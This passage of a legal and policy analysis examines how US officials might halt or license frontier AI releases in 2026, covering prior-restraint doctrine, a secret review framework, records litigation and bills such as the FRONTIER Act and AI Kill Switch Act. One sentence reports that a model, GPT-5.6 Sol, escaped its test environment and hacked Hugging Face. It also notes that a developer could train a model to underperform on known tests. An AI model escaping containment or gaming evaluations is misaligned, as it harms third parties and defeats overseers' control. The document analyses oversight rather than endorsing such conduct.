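If courts treat models or their answers as speech, a licensing rule will need the safeguards that developed from *Freedman v. Maryland*. The table compares Lutnick's letter, the kind of review OpenAI went through with GPT-5.6, and a statute that Congress has not passed.

| Safeguard | Secret letter to one company | Voluntary review backed by pressure | Statute with standards and appeal |
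|---|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | None published | Secret threshold for early access; no published test for clearance | Congress defines the dangerous capabilities |
| Prompt decision | No end date; almost three weeks for Fable | 30-day limit on early access; no deadline for clearance | Fixed deadline, after which the developer may release the model |
| Court review | The company must sue, on limited grounds | No order to challenge | The agency must go to court to extend a halt |
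| Burden of proof | In practice, on the company | In practice, on the company | On the government |

The letter does poorly on each of these criteria. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the government does not publish such letters, but often follows them with a public rule. Keeping a letter private is easier to defend when it stops one chip company from supplying one buyer than when it closes a service used around the world. Just Security adds that, without broader safety rules for AI, the department may have no alternative to private orders of this kind.

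A company that freely agrees to government review has no grounds for complaint, but making review voluntary does not remove the legal risk, because an agency can censor without any power to ban. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court treated the commission's practice as an informal system of prior restraint with none of the usual safeguards.

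OpenAI's position in June 2026 was similar in one way, because officials had just shut down a rival's models and OpenAI waited for their clearance. But OpenAI proposed the first customers itself, and nobody has reported a direct threat against it. A court would want evidence of a threat, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator is unlikely to provide any.

Anthropic has sued over the Pentagon's decision to declare it a supply-chain risk, which it argues was punishment for refusing to allow certain military uses. EFF, which backed the company in court, reports that one court issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions. But a divided appeals court in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude models from its supply chain, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked that court to reconsider.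 These cases concern what the government buys, so they give only indirect guidance on when it may stop a release.

A statute could include all four safeguards, and Mark and Scher expect courts would uphold it. They also think Congress would have to pass such a statute, because the Supreme Court does not let agencies assume powers of great economic and political importance without clear authorisation.

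However, part of their design conflicts with the safeguards they endorse. They want companies to prove a model is safe before marketing it, as drug makers do, whereas *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the censor. The conflict disappears if models are not speech. If they are, Congress could require the company to hand over its test results and require the government to prove that those results justify a refusal. Testers often cannot prove that a frontier model is either safe or dangerous, and in those cases whoever has the burden of proof will lose.

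### Refusals negotiated with the government

Officials can also affect speech by influencing which requests a model refuses. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that government testers had examined. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, an essay from SpeechMap, which measures what AI models will and won't discuss, calls the result the first speech boundary that a company negotiated with a government for a frontier model. (The author drafted the essay with Fable 5's help.) Before the shutdown, Anthropic could have loosened its filters whenever it liked. No published rule forbids that now, but Anthropic could hardly do it without risking another order.

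SpeechMap compares this with the licensing of printing presses, which left people free to talk but controlled the machine that let them reach many readers. As more people write with AI models, a model's refusal to help with a subject means they can still write about it, but with more effort.

Outsiders cannot tell how much officials asked for. Fable's filters also cover biology, and soon after the launch reporters found that they blocked a question about what mitochondria are. Officials may have made no demands about biology, or the filters may already have been strict enough to satisfy them, and the public would see the same model either way. In early tests of the restored model, SpeechMap found changes on only a small fraction of its prompts.

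The argument is weak for requests to write a working attack, because refusing one resembles refusing to hand over a tool. It is stronger when the filter blocks an explanation of how a flaw works, which a magazine could lawfully print. SpeechMap goes too far in suggesting that free-speech law offers protection only when officials target speech. Courts also review rules that restrict speech as a side effect, though less strictly.

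Proof is a more serious obstacle. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit by people who accused federal officials of pressing social media companies to remove posts, largely because they could not trace the removals to the officials. A Fable user whose request was refused would have the same trouble tracing the refusal to the government. SpeechMap therefore asks the government to publish what it demanded, under what authority and by what standard. Officials could do that without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

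### What it would take to classify AI research

A paper on a better training method is plainly speech, which makes it the closest match to Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model for AI research, comparing computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. Under this model, agencies could classify sensitive research even if it came from outside the government, and anyone who published it would face consequences like those for publishing other classified information.

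They accept that this would be a classic prior restraint, because officials would be forbidding publication of a paper because of its content. They think company research might get less protection than academic work. That seems doubtful, since the weaker protection for commercial speech mainly concerns advertising, and a scientific paper is not an advertisement just because a company employs its author.

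Congress could pass the express statute that Justice White found missing in the Pentagon Papers case. But if a court applied Justice Stewart's test, the government would still have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher recognise that their scheme may depend on persuading a court that misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) meets this test.

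For most papers the government would probably fail. A training method does harm only if someone uses it to train a model and then someone misuses that model or loses control of it. A single paper may also add little. If training methods become four times as efficient every year, a paper that cuts the computing needed by a fifth is worth about two months of ordinary progress. The government would have to show that those two months matter, that rivals do not already have the method, and that they would not soon find it themselves.

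The evidence is mixed on how easily others could rediscover a secret method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods in the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Many laboratories could afford that. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, and far fewer organisations can test them at full scale. A court might therefore believe that secrecy would work for a method already proven on a very large model. The companies that run such tests already have commercial reasons to keep the results secret, so a classification law would mostly restrain academics and developers of open models.

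The government would have a better case against a paper that gave attackers a ready-to-use method for defeating the safeguards on models already in use. Harm could follow within hours, and independent experts could test the method for the judge, whereas Judge Warren had no comparable test in the *Progressive* case.

### Reviewing AI papers before publication

In a 2026 paper, Scher, who co-wrote the legal analysis with Mark, considers how governments could enforce an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The paper lists 28 possible measures, including one under which organisations and researchers whose work comes close to the banned kind would submit their results to inspectors before publication. The inspectors would check that the work did not break the agreement, perhaps using automated classifiers to save time. Scher cites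 the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents, but ranks this measure eighth of the 12 for organisations known to the inspectors. Automated review of their code and full-time resident auditors rank highest.

The outline sets no deadline for the inspectors, gives the author no appeal, and deliberately does not specify which research to ban. American courts would probably reject a licensing scheme with those gaps, and a treaty cannot override the First Amendment. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

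Reviewing papers would also do little to stop a secret project, which has no reason to publish. Inspecting training runs in large data centres would probably be more effective. It would probably also be easier to defend in court, because training a model is not publishing. Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of the research, and notes that monitoring them raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

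*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) would leave such decisions to the research community. Navaie, of Lancaster University, proposes a code of eight principles that journals, conferences, funders and laboratories could apply to AI safety research. The code includes a procedure for ruling on information hazards and four levels of disclosure, meant to reconcile openness with commercial secrecy and the risk of spreading dangerous information. A private journal that followed the code could reject a paper without imposing a prior restraint. A committee of researchers could also explain its decisions and hear appeals, which would give authors more protection than Anthropic had in June.

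However, withholding details makes results harder to check, and safety researchers may already check one another's work too little. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent test of its central claim. Navaie scored the papers alone, and the sample was so small that the true share of papers citing such a test could be as high as 28%. Independent checkers would therefore need access to the full version of a restricted paper, as approved scientists have to the withheld data on DNA screening. The code would also have the same weakness as the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s. Authors who disagreed with a ruling could publish elsewhere, and companies could keep their most important research out of the process.

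## July–December 2026: Who should have the power to stop a release

US agencies finished their rules for reviewing powerful AI models in August 2026 but did not publish them. Meanwhile, members of Congress proposed letting a cabinet secretary halt a model under a public statute. By early December Congress had passed no such law, and a White House task force was still working out what the federal government should be responsible for.

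### A framework that only some companies have read

Executive Order 14409 had told the agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to the most capable models. By early July, the government was discussing release standards with companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final but did not disclose the document or the date when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the government gets a 30-day preview of a model and that the tests and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

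*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) quotes three people familiar with the framework who say it does not apply to models with open weights. If so, it leaves out the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Officials have plausible reasons for the exemption, since open models still trail the best American ones and many come from Chinese companies that are unlikely to volunteer for an American review. But an open model could pass the same cyber threshold some months later and reach the public without officials examining it first.

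In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy favours the largest companies. Officials had previewed the rules to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that knows the rules can plan its tests and launch dates around them. The advantage may be small for now, because the framework would not cover most of the companies left out, but it would grow if those companies' models improved.

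In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, listed what was still unclear in mid-October: which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI because it depends on American companies for early access to models.

### The lawsuit over the records

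Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group sued on 1 September. The group argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could have them, without congressional oversight. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's description of a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

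On 30 October the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September. The government had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, which contains 30 records totalling 60 pages:

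- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, is the record that the government cites on its legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that name the partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

The government says that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and it also claims exemptions for confidential business information and internal deliberations. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but Constantin reported in August that the framework was not classified, although its tests and thresholds were. The government's claim and Constantin's report could both be true if some passages are classified. Agencies normally have to release whatever they can reasonably separate from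 the secret parts, but the government says it can separate nothing in the 60 pages.

Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them. But officials could publish the procedure, including who makes each decision, how long it may take and what a company can do if it disagrees, without telling hackers anything useful.

There is also little on record about legal authority. The draft dates from nine days before President Trump signed the June order and two months before the agencies finished the framework. The list includes no later legal analysis, though officials may have written one. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims by 6 November.

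### Voluntary review or licensing

In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the White House now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and that these powers together amount to licensing. He also wrote the October piece, so the two articles represent one critic's view. He warns that because the rules are secret, officials could approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. This example is hypothetical, and nobody has reported such a case.

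The administration answers that the scheme is voluntary. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, and at the end of September the government chose self-regulation again. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord, binding only morally, on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

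The 28 messages partly support both sides. They show officials clearing early users for about twelve weeks, starting the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. But the June order provides for companies and officials to choose early partners together, and the government says it drew the names from customer lists submitted by the companies. Approving a list of early users is also a smaller power than approving a public launch. OpenAI did wait for clearance before launching GPT-5.6 to the public, so the charge of licensing is well founded in that case. The released evidence does not settle whether officials have cleared later launches in the same way.

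### Jay Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the president's preferred term for AI. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). 鲍's *“AI沙皇”人选定了*, a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, lists Vice President JD Vance, Pete Hegseth and Scott Bessent among the other members. The group is supposed to review existing law and possible legislation without replacing the industry's self-regulation.

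Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) says that the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to determine the government's responsibility. The task force also aims to prevent overregulation, according to the title of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Trump had not said what powers the group would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

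The 120 days began on 15 October, when the group adopted its charter, and end on 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The group's leaders told companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but named no penalty.

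### What other reviewers can do

Governments already run many kinds of review, and the reviewers' powers vary widely:

| Reviewer | What it reviews | Can it block? | Who must prove the case | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | New medicines | Yes, before sale | The company | 180 days in statute; usual target ten months | Agency hearing, then a federal appeals court |
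| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Aircraft designs | Yes, before service | The manufacturer | None on the agency | Federal appeals court |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Civilian reactors and nuclear materials | Yes, before construction or operation | The applicant | 18 months for new reactors, under a 2025 presidential order | Commission hearing, then a federal appeals court |
| Energy Department | Information on nuclear weapons and fissile material | Yes, by classifying it; courts can then stop or punish disclosure | The author in practice; the government if it sues | None | None before publication; the author can contest an injunction |
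| Patent Office | Patent applications | Yes, when a defence agency asks | The agency must conclude that disclosure would do harm | One year, renewable | Commerce secretary |
| NSABB | Dual-use biology | No | Nobody | None | Not needed |
| CAISI | AI models, mostly by agreement | No | Nobody | Depends on the agreement | Not needed |
| UK AISI | AI models, usually by agreement | No | Nobody | Depends on the agreement | Not needed |
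| EU AI Office | General-purpose AI models | Not before launch; can restrict or withdraw them later | The developer documents compliance; the office must justify an order | None before launch | EU courts |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Public AI services | Yes, before launch | The company | None in the 2023 measures | None in the 2023 measures |

Product regulators can usually block a release, but most reviewers of technical information lack that power. The FDA can keep a medicine off the market, but it cannot stop the manufacturer from publishing an article about how the medicine works. An aircraft design that regulators reject may still appear in an engineering journal. Product regulators can therefore put the burden of proof on the applicant without censoring anyone.

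Nuclear and patent secrecy are the exceptions. Both grew out of wartime weapons work, and in both the government had advantages it lacks elsewhere. It already knew most of the nuclear secrets it was protecting, and inventors bring their work to the Patent Office because they want patents. NSABB had neither advantage when it reviewed the H5N1 papers.

A hosted AI model looks like the products in the upper rows, since a company sells it and can withdraw it. European and Chinese officials regulate it as a product. Published weights are harder to classify because they are both a working product and something that researchers study. An American agency with a veto over both would probably have a stronger legal basis for blocking a hosted service than for blocking the publication of weights.

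The comparison with medicines and aircraft is also weaker because there are no agreed tests yet for AI models like those the FDA and the FAA rely on.

### Approval before release and emergency halts

People often use "blocking" a model to refer to two different powers. Under routine approval, developers can't release a covered model until an official agrees, so officials can stop a release by doing nothing. Under an emergency power, developers can release models unless an official intervenes, and the official has to justify intervening.

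Requiring approval for every release can cause much more delay than using emergency orders to stop particular ones. Suppose companies release 20 frontier models a year. A compulsory 30-day wait for each would total 600 days of delay, while one 45-day emergency order would cause 45. Approval would have to prevent enough additional harm to justify the other 555 days. The delay would be much shorter if officials could do their tests while the company was still finishing its own.

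The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to requiring routine government approval before release. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over materials on request, including model weights. The bill would ban them from releasing a model without complying, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A developer that complied could release its model even if it scored badly, so the department would not have a full veto. The department would use the test results to recommend permanent rules to Congress.

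The FRONTIER Act would create an emergency power. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill, whose text is dated 22 July 2026. It would also require published safety frameworks, yearly audits and incident reports. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would proceed in steps:

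1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A final order needs a written finding, expires after 90 days and can continue only if the secretary makes a fresh finding.
3. Each order must give its basis and the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed.
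4. The developer can ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the secretary has the burden of justifying the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

A company that broke an order could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation. If a final order immediately followed a provisional one, a model could be offline for 135 days, about seven times as long as Fable 5 was, before the secretary had to make a new finding. The procedure also falls short of *Freedman v. Maryland* in one way, because the developer has to start the challenge, whereas *Freedman* required the film censor to go to court.

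The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. For weapons, including cyber weapons, the definition applies only if the model provides help that "is not publicly available". That condition would matter in another dispute like the one over Fable, in which Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws. But the bill excuses information that people can find elsewhere only if the source is "other than a foundation model". A company could cite the first passage to argue that its rivals' models count as public help, and the government could cite the second to argue that they do not.

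The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier could not block a release, but would have to refer an imminent danger to the secretary within 72 hours. Congress would get a copy of every emergency order. Federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under this section, so it would limit the executive as well as empower it. An official might still try an export-control letter on a different ground, such as foreign espionage. In return for these federal rules, states could no longer impose new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

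The AI Kill Switch Act focuses on models that have already gone wrong. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use it, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes responses scaled to the severity of an incident, but mentions no time limit or appeal.

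| Bill | Who would hold the power | Kind of power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy secretary | Compulsory testing as a condition of release | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | Introduced in the House in summer 2026; not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Orders to slow or shut down a dangerous system | Introduced in the House in July 2026; not law |

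Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that the government be able to block a model that failed an outside assessment, which combines the two approaches. Officials could act only after a bad result, so a slow reviewer could not stop a model by inaction. The proposal gives the assessors a lot of influence, and its success would depend on who chose and paid them.

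### A regulator modelled on finance

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokers fund FINRA, which polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Review would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of release in the United States once the process had proved effective. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, developed with Bessent's involvement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

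Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, wrote that analysis with two colleagues. They think the model is reasonable but worry about who would pay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings were far too generous. Nguyen and his colleagues therefore want money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining "safe", while companies pay for shared testing equipment. The FRONTIER Act has a milder form of the same problem. Each developer would hire its own verifier, but the government would license only verifiers that had shown their independence.

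They add that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. FINRA has never faced this problem because brokers' accounts can't be used as weapons.

FINRA has real power only because federal law requires most brokers to join it. Without such a law, membership of an AI body would be voluntary, and the company whose release most needed stopping might not join. Even with a law, a private body probably could not make the final decision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the court thought FINRA was probably exercising too much government power for a private organisation.

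A self-regulatory body became more likely in the autumn. The September accord encourages companies to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Clayton used to chair the SEC. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen predicted that Clayton would quietly let the six signatories set one up. Nguyen thought nobody would trust them to define safety alone, and suggested adding hospitals, banks, public-interest groups and government laboratories as members. By early December the task force had not announced such a body.

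### Whether officials need a special power

The argument for a veto is strongest for published weights. Nobody can recall them, so any useful power has to apply before the upload.

Developers also have a conflict of interest, because they judge their own products and have a great deal of money at stake. OpenAI judged its own product severely when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but no rule requires other companies to do the same.

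Competition makes voluntary review hard to sustain. If a new model stays ahead of its rivals for three months, a company that gives the government 30 days to review it loses a third of the lead that a rival could keep by skipping review. Companies might all prefer a rule that delayed everyone equally. They could agree on one among themselves, but only a law could require newcomers to follow it.

The first argument against a veto is that if few models are dangerous, the tests will flag more safe models than dangerous ones. This is a more serious objection to a permanent refusal than to a short halt, which leaves time for a second test.

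Officials may also use the power for other purposes, such as favouring some companies over others. The administration that restricted Anthropic's models in June was fighting the company in court, and any later administration could have its own favourites. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can answer that written findings, a hearing and a report to Congress would make favouritism harder to hide. Those safeguards would help, but they would not cover informal pressure, such as a telephone call, and a company might give in to that before the secretary signed anything.

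A national veto also applies to only some developers. American officials cannot stop a Chinese company from posting its weights, and the FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, far more than Kimi K2 needed. The bill would let officials raise that threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods keep making smaller models more capable for the same amount of computation. If open models will soon match a capability, a veto over American companies delays its spread by some months at most, and the delay helps only if defenders use the time.

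Some opponents think existing law is enough. The Commerce Department shut down two models in an afternoon, and prosecutors can already charge people who use a model to commit crimes. Lieu's office replies that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law". That law applied because of the users' nationality, not the model's danger, and it gave Anthropic no hearing or end date. Existing law may therefore give officials enough power to stop a release, and the best reason to replace it may be that it does little to protect the company.

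A power to stop releases would also fail to prevent harm that a model does during testing. According to Lieu's office, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The FRONTIER Act addresses this danger by covering development and internal use. A system modeled on drug approval would have to regulate testing as well as release, just as the FDA regulates both clinical trials and drug sales.

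### One disputed model under three systems

Suppose an American company is about to offer a new model through hosted access. An outside tester has the model attack a well-defended test network ten times, and it succeeds three times. The best model already on sale succeeds once in ten attempts. The tester thinks the new model is a dangerous advance, but the company attributes the difference to luck.

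The company could be right. If both models succeeded 20% of the time, a gap at least that large would appear in about 40% of such comparisons. If the true rates are 30% and 10%, testers would need about 60 attempts by each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could probably finish those within a month.

Under the voluntary framework, the director of the NSA uses a secret threshold to decide whether the model is covered. If it is, the company may give officials up to 30 days, which is long enough for the extra attempts. After that, the company decides what to do, even if the officials are still worried. They can try to persuade it, or look for another law, as Howard Lutnick did. If they only apply pressure, there is no order for the company to appeal.

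Under the FRONTIER Act, the release goes ahead unless the commerce secretary acts. The secretary could issue a provisional order within days, but would need to connect the test to an impending risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Three successes on a practice network are weak evidence of that. If the secretary issued the order anyway, the company could demand a hearing, and the 45 days would leave enough time to run the extra attempts. The order would lose its basis if those attempts showed no real difference. If they confirmed the tester's fears, a final order could keep the model offline for another 90 days while the company improved its safeguards.

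A system like the FDA's would keep the model off the market until the company proved it safe. The tester's result would count against the model, and the company would have to pay for the extra attempts and probably for much else. At the FDA's usual pace, a decision would take about ten months. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a seven-month lead, and a model with that lead would be behind its rivals by the time officials approved it.

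| System | Who decides | How fast | What happens if the evidence stays unclear | The company's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | The company, after officials' review | Up to 30 days | The company may release the model | None needed without an order; none available against informal pressure |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Days for a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days | The order should fail at a hearing | Administrative hearing, then federal court |
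| FDA-style approval | An agency | About ten months | The model stays off the market | More evidence, an agency hearing, then an appeals court |

The emergency order seems the best fit for this model. It allows time for the month of testing that can settle the question, and it requires the government to justify the delay.

If the company plans to publish the weights, the voluntary framework reportedly would not apply. An emergency order would work only if the secretary learned of the danger and signed the order before the upload. The FRONTIER Act would require a new risk assessment when a company releases the weights of an existing model, but the company could publish its report on the same day as the weights, so the secretary might have no warning. Of the three systems, only approval in advance would guarantee that an official examined the model before the weights were published.
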